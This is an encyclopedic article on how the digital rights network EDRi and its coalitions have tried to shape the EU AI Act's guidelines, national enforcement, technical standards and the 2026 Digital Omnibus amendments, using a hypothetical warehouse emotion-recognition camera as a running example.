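# European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the implementation of the EU AI Act: guidelines, enforcement, standards and the Digital Omnibus

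## EDRi and what the AI Act left to be decided after its adoption

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of non-governmental organisations that campaign for rights and freedoms online, with a joint office in Brussels that lobbies EU institutions. From 2020 it coordinated a broad civil society campaign on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others. How these rules apply to a given product depends heavily on guidelines, technical standards and national authorities, many of which were not yet in place when the Act became law. EDRi has since tried to influence how these gaps are filled, and later to stop the EU from rewriting the Act itself.

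### The network, its money and its allies

EDRi's current directory, *Our Network*, lists 68 organisations: 50 members, 8 affiliates and 10 observers. They include the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States. Only members vote at the General Assembly. A member must be a non-profit, be independent of commercial and political interests, and have recommendations from three existing members. Affiliates are candidates who normally become members within two years, while observers, such as Amnesty International, join the discussions. EDRi welcomed five new members at its 2026 assembly in Warsaw, according to the Greek member Homo Digitalis.

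EDRi's Brussels office had 19 full-time staff and one part-timer at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and they covered encryption, spyware, data protection and platform regulation as well as AI. Income that year was €2.47 million, of which 72% came from foundations, including the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation, 17% from companies and 5% from the network's own fees. According to EDRi's *Funding* page, company money may make up at most 30% of the yearly budget, and no single corporate donation may exceed 7.5% of the previous year's income. Vodafone Germany gave €250,000 in 2025, about a tenth of that year's income. A single donation of that size would be within the limit only if EDRi's 2024 income was above €3.3 million.

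With so few staff, EDRi works mostly through other organisations. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Sarah Chander, who led the coalition's core group during the negotiations, said that EDRi began building the AI Act coalition in 2020, before the European Commission published its proposal. The core group now has about 20 active EDRi members and some close allies. The wider coalition includes organisations from well outside digital rights, such as the European Disability Forum.

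In February 2023, a working group on migration became a separate coalition, #ProtectNotSurveil, which focuses on the use of AI against migrants and racialised people. Its founders had to argue for this focus with their own allies as well as with EU officials. Caterina Rodelli of the campaign group Access Now recalled in the same interview that some people in the digital rights field did not consider migration a digital rights issue. By March 2024 the coalition had 15 organisations, including EDRi, and three researchers.

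This work typically produces a joint text. *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, a January 2025 statement by the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition on the Commission's forthcoming guidelines, was signed by 23 organisations and four academics. In late 2025 EDRi brought together more than 130 organisations to call for the EU's digital laws to be left unchanged. It also writes guides to answering public consultations, so that groups without an AI specialist can send the Commission the same demands. The core group ran a webinar for organisations that wanted to apply for the Act's Advisory Forum.

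The long lists of signatures show broad support, but the people behind the texts overlap a good deal. Alyna Smith, who helped to steer #ProtectNotSurveil, is vice-president of EDRi's board. Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) also sits on that board. She is the first author of *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), an enforcement handbook for campaigners and funders in which she and her colleagues thank the AI coalition that EDRi coordinates. The European AI & Society Fund, which published the handbook, helps to finance EDRi. Agreement between EDRi, ECNL and "the coalition" is therefore closer to one considered opinion than to three independent ones.

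### EDRi's verdict in 2024

EDRi wanted a law on AI but thought the AI Act was too weak. On the day the Act entered into force, EDRi asked in a post whether it had put people and human rights at its centre, and answered "Not really", though with "some silver linings". EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* (2025) called the law a landmark that proved governments can draw red lines, but described civil society as "generally lukewarm" about the result. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis to which EDRi's Ella Jakubowska contributed, gives the reasons. It credits the Act with a public database of high-risk systems, impact assessments, a right to complain and several partial bans, but finds that nearly all of these make exceptions for police, migration or security authorities. Police and migration authorities register their systems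 in a part of the database that the public cannot see. Emotion recognition is illegal in offices and schools but legal for police and border guards. The bans do not cover facial recognition on recorded footage, and AI that governments use solely for national security falls outside the Act. EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2024) described the outcome as a "parallel legal framework" for these authorities, and added that the AI in the EU's large migration databases need not comply until 2030.

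### How the Act works

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Most systems sit near the bottom, where the Act demands little or nothing. At the top are the prohibited practices of Article 5. The Act as adopted had eight of them:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
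- untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education;
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics;
- real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, by police in public places.

Several of these bans have conditions or exceptions, and much of the later argument is about how wide the exceptions are.

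High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. They are legal but subject to duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. According to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and migration.

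Under the Annex III filter, a provider may conclude that its listed system does not pose a significant risk, and so avoid the duties. It must then register the system and document its reasons. The joint analysis blamed industry lobbying for this clause and called the result "a self-regulatory exercise".

The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their own work. A firm that sells software for sorting CVs is a provider, and an employer that buys it is a deployer. Most of the technical work falls to providers. Certain deployers, chiefly public bodies, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they use a high-risk system, recording who could be harmed and how they would respond. EDRi and its allies had campaigned for this assessment but were unhappy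 with the final version, because it does not explicitly require deployers to prevent the harms they identify and does not require them to consult the people affected.

*Article 113*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original provision, gives the timetable that lawmakers agreed in 2024. The dates for high-risk systems have since changed.

| Original date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
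| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties, and on the bodies that assess high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, including the duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties for Annex I systems |

The bans took effect six months before the chapters on governance and penalties, so they could not at first be enforced through the Act itself. In March 2025, during that gap, Hungary adopted amendments that, according to EDRi, allow live facial recognition against protesters, including people at Budapest Pride, and for minor offences. EDRi argues that this does not meet the Act's conditions for police use, and complains that the EU did not intervene.

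### Who decides the rest

Article 5 is short, and its key terms are open to interpretation. For example, it is debatable whether "social scoring" includes a welfare office ranking claimants by risk of fraud, or whether a system that detects aggression is an emotion recognition system. The Commission addresses such questions, as well as the rules on high-risk classification, in guidelines. These do not bind the courts, but companies and authorities can be expected to follow them until a court rules otherwise. Campaign groups have good reason to try to influence the guidelines, because a sentence in them can, without a parliamentary vote, narrow an exception that took years to negotiate.

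The Act can tell providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and use good data, but engineers need to know which tests to run and what result counts as a pass. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. A European standards organisation writes them at the Commission's request, and once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for drafting the AI Act's standards. Companies can prove compliance by other means, but the presumption gives them a strong reason to follow the standards. The coalition is worried about who takes part in the drafting. In its statement on the Act's entry into force, which ARTICLE 19 published in its own version as *EU: Modest step taken as AI law comes into effect* (2024), the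 coalition called standard-setting "often opaque" and warned that it favours private companies and could undermine the Act's rules.

Enforcement is mostly national. Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems and can order corrections or withdrawals and impose fines. People who believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to them. Article 77 also entitles fundamental rights bodies, such as equality or data protection authorities, to see the documentation on high-risk systems. How much all these bodies achieve will depend on their staff, their budgets and their independence from the governments whose systems they may have to inspect. National parliaments also have some freedom to set their own rules, and EDRi has urged them to pass stricter bans on facial recognition in public places, where the Act allows it.

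Finally, the EU can change the Act. The Commission proposed to do so in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One part, the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act, while a separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, would amend data protection and other data laws. The European Parliament and the member states' governments amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its recitals list delays in drafting standards and in national arrangements, such as appointing authorities, among the reasons for the change, so the four processes are not independent of one another.

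### A camera sold as a safety device

Suppose a company sells warehouses a camera system that watches workers' faces and raises an alarm when it detects "aggression". The AI Act prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety purposes, and the company markets its camera as a safety device.

Whether that works depends first on the Commission's guidelines. In January 2025 the two coalitions asked for a clear line between real medical equipment, such as heart monitors, and systems that claim to infer emotions. They said that aggression detection, for example, should never qualify as a safety device, partly because they consider the science behind it fundamentally flawed. On that reading the camera has been illegal since 2 February 2025, while a looser reading would make it legal but high-risk, because emotion recognition is also on the Annex III list.

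As a high-risk system, the camera would need risk management, suitable data and human oversight. The Act leaves the standards to specify how often it may mistake a tired face for an angry one, and on whose faces the company has to test it. Under the original timetable these duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, and any postponement by lawmakers gives the company more time to sell the camera without meeting them.

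A national authority would still have to examine the case. Much depends on the company's paperwork, because the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases classification on the intended purpose "as specified by the provider". The company writes "safety" in its manual, but an employer might then use the alarms to decide whose contract to renew. That is hard to describe as safety, and nobody outside the warehouse will know about it unless a worker complains or an inspector asks for the records. If the company sold the same camera to a police force instead, the workplace ban would not apply, and the entry in the EU database would be closed to the public.

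## What EDRi asked of the guidelines on prohibited practices, and what they say

The maker of the warehouse camera would look for an answer in the Commission's guidelines on Article 5. The European Commission (2024) consulted on them for four weeks, until 11 December 2024, and asked for practical examples. EDRi and its allies published their joint statement in January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) appeared on 4 February, two days after the bans took effect. The European Commission's companion *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) came out the same week.

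Neither text is binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Even so, a Commission official told reporters that the guidelines were also meant for market surveillance authorities, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. The Commission plans to review its guidelines on the bans regularly and has reason to do so soon, because lawmakers added two more bans in 2026.

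### The consultation and the result

The AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition also criticised the consultation itself. They said the Commission gave little notice and little time, published no draft, offered no accessible formats, and set strict character limits for complicated and sometimes leading questions. For example, they pointed to a question on the definition of AI that asked only which systems the definition should exclude, so anyone who wanted a wider definition had to make that point elsewhere.

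Without a published draft, it is hard to tell whether the campaigners changed the guidelines. They did ask the Commission for two specific changes to the consultation text: to delete its proposed definition of a facial image database, and to drop a broad reading of one exception to the ban on biometric categorisation. The final guidelines contain a definition of such a database and the same broad reading. These are only two cases, but they do not suggest that the statement had much effect on the wording.

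The table compares the coalitions' demands with the February text. The verdicts come from reading the two documents side by side, and EDRi might disagree with some of them. The last column matters because guidelines can interpret Article 5 but cannot extend it.

| Demand | Outcome | Did the Act leave room for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, rule-based systems count as AI | Partly met | Only in part |
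| The social scoring ban covers welfare | Met | Yes |
| It also covers migration and policing | Partly met | Yes |
| The crime prediction ban covers police risk scores for children | Met | Yes |
| It also covers administrative offences and migration risk scores | Not met | Not for administrative offences; for migration, only where the conduct is a crime |
| The face scraping ban covers firms that claim to store only links | Partly met | Yes |
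| Every scraped face must have a link to a crime | Not met | No |
| "Aggression detection" is never a safety device | Partly met | Doubtful |
| The biometric categorisation ban covers ethnicity and gender identity | Not met | Arguable for ethnicity, doubtful for gender identity |
| Only police may use the exception for labelling datasets | Not met | Doubtful |
| A poster about cameras does not make passers-by "actively involved" | Met | Yes |
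| Facial recognition counts as "real-time" for at least 24 hours | Not met | Doubtful |
| Building real-time systems for export is illegal | Not met | No |
| Fundamental rights guide the interpretation of every ban | Partly met | Yes |

The Commission met three of these 14 demands in full and five in part. It did not flatly refuse any demand that the Act clearly allowed. In most cases where the coalitions did not get what they wanted in 2025, they had already lost the point in the negotiations on the Act, or the Act's wording was vague enough to let the Commission choose the narrower ban.

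On fundamental rights, the coalitions wanted the Commission to read the bans broadly to prevent harm. The Commission instead undertook to interpret them "in a proportionate manner", protecting rights and safety while also promoting innovation and legal certainty. In places it does rely on fundamental rights to narrow an exception, most clearly for emotion recognition at work.

### Which software counts as AI

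The bans in Article 5 apply only to AI systems, so they do not cover a public body's software if it falls outside the definition. The coalitions feared that developers would exploit this by turning an AI system into a set of fixed rules that does the same job with the same risks. Their example was SyRI, a Dutch government system for flagging possible welfare fraud. They wrote that it had seemed simple and explainable but had devastating consequences, especially for racialised people and those with a migrant background. A Dutch court found it unlawful in 2020.

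The European Commission's test for AI is whether a system can infer from its input how to generate an output. Machine learning qualifies, and so do systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. A system can therefore be AI without learning from data, which is part of what the coalitions wanted. Software that only carries out fixed, human-written instructions is not AI. The Commission had little choice about this exclusion, because recital 12 of the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Recitals only explain a law, but the Commission could hardly advise companies to assume the opposite.

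The Commission had more choice about simple statistics. The guidelines also exclude systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. That exclusion is fairly harmless. A passage on mathematical optimisation is more awkward because it mentions linear and logistic regression among the traditional methods that stay outside the definition. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. The passage is mainly about software that speeds up calculations, and elsewhere the Commission lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, but a supplier with a simple fraud model could still try to rely on the passage. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers,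 found the reasoning unclear, with "basic" rules seemingly excluded and complex ones included.

The two sets of guidelines are also hard to reconcile. In the guidelines on the bans, the Commission mentions SyRI in a footnote to an example of illegal social scoring. Under the companion guidelines, a similar system might not count as AI if officials had written its rules by hand.

### Scoring welfare claimants and refugees

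The ban on social scoring applies when an AI system evaluates people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment. That treatment must also be unjustified or disproportionate, or take place in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The coalitions wanted the Commission to say that this describes systems already in use in European welfare offices.

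The coalitions cited Denmark, where Amnesty International found that an algorithm called Really Single exposes people in unusual households to fraud investigations. These people include married people who live apart because of a disability and families with several generations living together. A second Danish model, Model Abroad, prioritises people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The coalitions' other example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a postcode could serve as a proxy for ethnicity or income.

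They got most of what they wanted on welfare. The European Commission calls "social behaviour" a broad term, and its list of personal characteristics includes address, family situation and household members. An extra inspection is enough to count as unfavourable treatment. A system can still be illegal if an official makes the final decision, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important role in it. In one example of an illegal system, a welfare agency looks for fraud using a spouse's nationality or a claimant's behaviour on social platforms. In another, which closely resembles the Dutch scandal, a tax authority uses low income and dual nationality to find child benefit fraud, and drives families into debt.

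Authorities may still score claimants for fraud using lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit. Of the two Danish algorithms, the one that uses foreign ties is probably harder to defend, because those ties look much like the spouse's nationality in the Commission's example. But if a benefit depends on living alone, the authority can argue that it needs household data, and the coalitions' complaint about Really Single then depends on whether the treatment is proportionate.

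The guidelines are weaker on migration and policing. The Commission accepts that the ban may apply to a system of cameras and motion sensors that assesses whether people in a refugee camp are likely to abscond. But it also says that authorities may use data from refugee camps, including on "behavioural compliance", to decide about resettlement or jobs, because such data is relevant. Police may combine data about people's behaviour from several contexts if it is relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is proportionate. The Act did not require the Commission to say this. Recital 31 protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose, but whether obedience in a camp is relevant to someone's chances of a job is a judgement. The Commission could have decided otherwise or left the question to the courts.

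### Predicting crime

The ban on crime prediction applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The coalitions acknowledged that predictions about places are legal, but asked the Commission to confirm that the ban covers systems like the Dutch ProKid, which predicted how likely people were to end up in police records.

The guidelines do not name ProKid, but one of their examples is very close to it. In that example, a police department scores children and adolescents for their risk of future violence and property crime, partly by the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents, and then registers and monitors them. The European Commission considers such a system "likely" to be illegal. To stop police from getting round the word "solely" by adding a token extra factor, the Commission also says that any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful".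 If police feed a neighbourhood's risk score into the profile of someone who lives there, the system no longer counts as a prediction about a place.

The coalitions also wanted the ban to cover behaviour with administrative consequences. That would have contradicted the Act, which refers to criminal offences, and the Commission excludes administrative ones. However, governments cannot escape the ban just by reclassifying a crime as an administrative offence, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law and the Court of Justice can disregard the national classification.

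This could matter for migration, where the coalitions argued that a risk score amounts to a crime prediction if the state treats irregular status, or being a risk to public security, as criminal. They named ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visa-exempt travellers before they set off, but the chapter on crime prediction does not mention it. The Commission could have said how the ban applies where irregular entry or stay is a crime, but it could not have used a clause about criminal offences to ban every migration risk score.

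### Faces from the internet

The demand on face scraping concerned two companies, Clearview AI and PimEyes, which let users search for a person by uploading a photo. According to the coalitions, both claim to store only web addresses or biographical information, not the facial images themselves. A narrow definition of a "facial image database" would have left both outside the prohibition.

The European Commission adopted a broad definition of a database as any collection of data that a computer can search quickly. It may be temporary or decentralised, and it need not exist only for facial recognition. The main example is a company that scrapes photos from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo and turns the faces into mathematical representations for later comparison. A business like Clearview's would struggle to argue that this example doesn't apply to it.

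The Commission is more lenient towards a search engine that looks for a face online only after receiving a photo of it. It regards this as targeted scraping and doubts that the matches would form a database. Whether the ban covers a service like PimEyes therefore depends on whether it indexes faces in advance or searches afresh each time, a distinction the coalitions had not asked for.

They also wanted the guidelines to require a link to a crime for every face taken from the internet or CCTV, so that police could not collect the faces of bystanders in the same footage. The Commission did not add this condition and had no clear basis for adding it, since the Act bans only "untargeted" scraping. The Commission does say that scraping one group after another is illegal if the result is the same as scraping everybody.

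The ban does not cover databases that companies built before February 2025 unless the companies use AI scraping to expand them. Data protection law still applies to these databases, and the Commission is stricter on this point than in much of the document. It sees no legal basis for scraping faces indiscriminately to build such a database. A campaigner might have more success citing that statement in a data protection complaint than relying on Article 5.

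### The warehouse camera again

The European Commission did not adopt the blanket rule the coalitions wanted against selling "aggression detection" as a safety device, but its guidelines leave the company in the warehouse example few ways to justify its system. They classify a system as emotion recognition if it infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent, so the company cannot claim that its camera merely observes behaviour. The safety exception covers the protection of life and health but not of property. An employer has to show that the system is strictly necessary, that nothing less intrusive would work, and that the data serves no other purpose.

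Employers may not use related products to monitor general stress levels or detect burnout or depression, although they may measure stress where a lapse would be dangerous, for example around heavy machinery. The Commission also applies the workplace ban to job applicants. An employer who used the aggression alarms to decide whose contract to renew would break the law regardless of the manual's instructions, because the ban covers misuse as well as intended use.

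The remaining argument is that violence in a warehouse threatens life and health. The Commission shares some of the coalitions' doubts about the technology and repeats the Act's "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, but it does not conclude that an unreliable system can never be necessary. Lawmakers had the same doubts and wrote the exception anyway, so excluding all such systems from it would have been a bold reading of the Act. A national authority could still reach the same result case by case, by asking the company for evidence that the camera prevents injuries.

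None of this helps people outside work and education. For example, a station may use cameras to look for aggressive people in a crowd. The system remains legal even if the cameras also pick up the station's security staff, as long as the staff are not its target and the operator takes steps to protect them.

### Race, gender and the 24-hour rule

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use people's bodies or voices to infer characteristics on a fixed list, including race, sex life and sexual orientation. The coalitions wanted it to cover ethnicity and gender identity too, because a guess about these can easily become a guess about race or sexual orientation. The European Commission stresses that the list is limited. It describes software that estimates "age, gender, ethnicity" as a form of individual categorisation, but leaves open whether the ban applies. It could reasonably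 have said that inferring ethnicity amounts to inferring race. Gender identity is harder to include, since it is neither on the list nor the same as sexual orientation. As the text stands, the ban covers inferring race from someone's voice but not sorting people by skin colour.

The coalitions' case on the exception for labelling datasets was weaker than they thought. They considered the Act "clear" that only law enforcement could use the exception, but Article 5 exempts "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and then, separately, categorisation "in the area of law enforcement". The Commission's broader reading fits that wording at least as well. It also has a practical justification, because a developer has to label the images in a training set to check whether it has too few of one ethnic group. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, a law firm's commentary,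 also reads the exception as applying beyond law enforcement, for instance to medical images.

The remaining demands concerned police use of live facial recognition. The Commission agreed that people do not become active participants just by being told about cameras; they have to step in front of one consciously. It could not ban the development of live facial recognition systems for export, because this part of Article 5 prohibits only their use. A European company may therefore build and sell a system that police in its own country may use only in exceptional cases.

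The 24-hour rule was meant to stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting. The Act bans identification "without a significant delay" but does not define how long that is. According to Freshfields, the guidelines leave this to the individual case, but a delay is generally significant once the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. A full day would have been difficult to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to "limited short delays". Under the Commission's test, however, a delay can become significant within minutes. If police film a march at noon and run the faces through a database that evening, the ban does not apply, although most of the marchers would notice no difference. Such a search is classed as high-risk instead, so the marchers' protection depends on the duties attached to high-risk systems and on when those duties begin to apply.

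## National authorities, technical standards and the delay of the high-risk rules

A ban on emotion recognition helps warehouse workers only if an authority can enforce it. The Act leaves most enforcement to the member states, which had until 2 August 2025 to name the responsible bodies. Most missed the deadline. The technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, and in 2026 lawmakers postponed the duties for those systems.

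### The missing authorities

Each country needs two kinds of authority to implement the Act. Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale.

In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) of 23 September, seven weeks after the deadline, 31 organisations complained that almost no member state had done what the Act required. They asked the Commission to leave the Act unchanged and to use its oversight powers against governments that were late. They asked governments to pass the necessary laws before the end of 2025, give the authorities enough resources and involve civil society in their work. In the full text, available from the Austrian group epicenter.works,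 they explain that, as a result of the delays, the bans were in force but there was often nobody to enforce them, and a country without a law on penalties could not fine a company for breaking them.

The signatories held the Commission partly responsible, arguing that talk of "stopping the clock" on the Act and the Commission's silence about facial recognition in Hungary made governments afraid of wasting their effort on rules that might soon change. This can explain only part of the problem. Poland raised the idea of a pause with other governments in early June 2025, two months before the deadline, and a country on schedule would have had its plans well advanced by then. The argument is more convincing for the months that followed, when governments knew that the Commission was preparing to revise its digital laws.

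Progress remained slow. As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine member states that had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither.

| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
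| Partly clear | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Unclear | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

A warehouse worker in Belgium who wanted to complain about the aggression camera under the AI Act therefore had no designated authority to contact 16 months after the ban took effect. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against member states that are late, but two thirds of them were.

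Designating an authority doesn't guarantee good enforcement either. The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial, yet Hungary named its Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority. Hungary therefore counts as one of the nine clear cases, although EDRi accuses its government of breaking the Act's rules on facial recognition. Ireland instead spread the work across 15 existing bodies, which brings in more expertise but makes coordination harder.

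### The Advisory Forum

Campaigners also wanted a formal way to influence how the Commission carries out the Act. Article 67 provides for one through an Advisory Forum of companies, researchers and civil society, which can give opinions to the Commission and to the AI Board, where the member states meet. Applications closed in September 2025, but by April 2026 the Commission's AI Office had not chosen the members or given a clear timeline. In EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), 35 organisations and researchers complained that the AI Omnibus had instead been discussed in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry.

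The Commission appointed 174 members to the AI Act Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026, from more than 700 applicants. They first met on 19 June, when the negotiations on the AI Omnibus were almost over. According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), 36 of the members, about a fifth, represent non-profits. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, but academics also count as non-commercial, so this figure alone does not show that the Commission broke the rule.

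At the second meeting, on 16 November, the members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). One is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which signed EDRi's open letter. The other comes from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company. The members also discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents.

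It is unclear whether EDRi has its own seat on the Forum, but its board member Karolina Iwańska sits there for ECNL.

The Commission must also consult the Forum before requesting new standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). However, the Commission requested the standards for the high-risk rules long before the Forum existed.

### How a standard gets its legal effect

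The European Commission described the procedure in detail in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to the standards organisations. It first did so for AI in 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act, and replaced that request with a new one in 2025.
2. Experts in JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, write the drafts. National standards bodies appoint these experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, without a vote.
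3. The public can comment on a finished draft through the national bodies, whose formal vote then decides whether it becomes a European standard.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins.

Governments and the European Parliament can object after the citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it. By February 2026, the date of the reply, the Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act.

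In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The Commission also concluded that providers could not use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense.

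### Should engineers decide questions of rights?

EDRi's main objection to this system predates the Act. EDRi set it out in *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a paper on the draft law written with the European Disability Forum and ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting. The three organisations accepted that standards can usefully describe how to test or document a system. But they wanted lawmakers to keep any decision that requires "democratic scrutiny or legislative interpretation", and they considered fundamental rights to be outside the expertise of the standards organisations. They gave the draft Act's clause on bias in data as an example.

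The line is hard to draw for a hiring tool, for example. Engineers can agree on a way to measure whether the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but somebody also has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, which is a judgement about equality. Under the Commission's checklist, reviewers should look for tests that leave no room for arbitrary choices and standards that avoid interpreting the law. A bias test with a fixed pass mark would meet the first criterion but arguably not the second.

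If the standard sets no pass threshold, the provider has to choose one, which is hardly more democratic than leaving the choice to a committee. EDRi and its co-authors wanted lawmakers to settle the political questions themselves by writing the requirements in enough detail, but the final Act did not go that far. They also wanted deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, because many harms depend on where and how someone uses a system. Article 27 contains a version of this requirement.

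Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, acknowledged that standards organisations tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A system that discriminates could still carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Hallensleben was speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying. In January 2025 the group published a count of JTC 21's members, which Kroet reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Of the 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

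The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. Both results could be right if many of the consultants, who were 17% of the members in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Who pays the consultants would then matter a great deal, but outsiders cannot check. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the questionnaire results are on the same platform, behind a login.

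The Commission also defended a large role for industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. Other interests have some influence. ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, not only those on AI. Even so, the Commission concedes that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

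### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. EDRi relied on the group's research in its own letters but was not the complainant. The complaint was based on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting of standards should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients, much as it does for its own expert groups.

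The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites its final version, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would also exclude companies that make AI systems, which have much of the expertise.

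That last point is a good reason not to copy the rules wholesale, but a weak one for keeping affiliations secret, since a committee can admit an engineer from Microsoft and still tell the public where she works. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, seems to have seen a similar gap. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for its detailed answers but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

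Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records no maladministration. She rejected the claim that the Commission had failed in its duties, finding that it reviews the content of standards properly and is working to bring in more civil society groups. She also encouraged it to press the standards organisations for more openness and made several suggestions, which the Commission is free to ignore. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the result two days later, under a headline that does not mention the finding of no maladministration.

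### The campaign to stop the clock

The late standards gave industry its best argument for a delay. A provider has to design, test and document a high-risk system before selling it. Without standards, it must guess what an authority will accept, and it may have to redo the work when the standards appear. At the start of July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives wrote to the Commission asking for a two-year pause and for enforcement to wait until practical standards and guidance were available. Airbus and Mistral AI were among the companies behind the letter, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

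On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "there is no stop the clock" and ruled out a pause or a grace period, according to the IAPP. He was talking about the deadlines already in law, however, and another spokesperson said that "all options" remained open for the planned simplification package.

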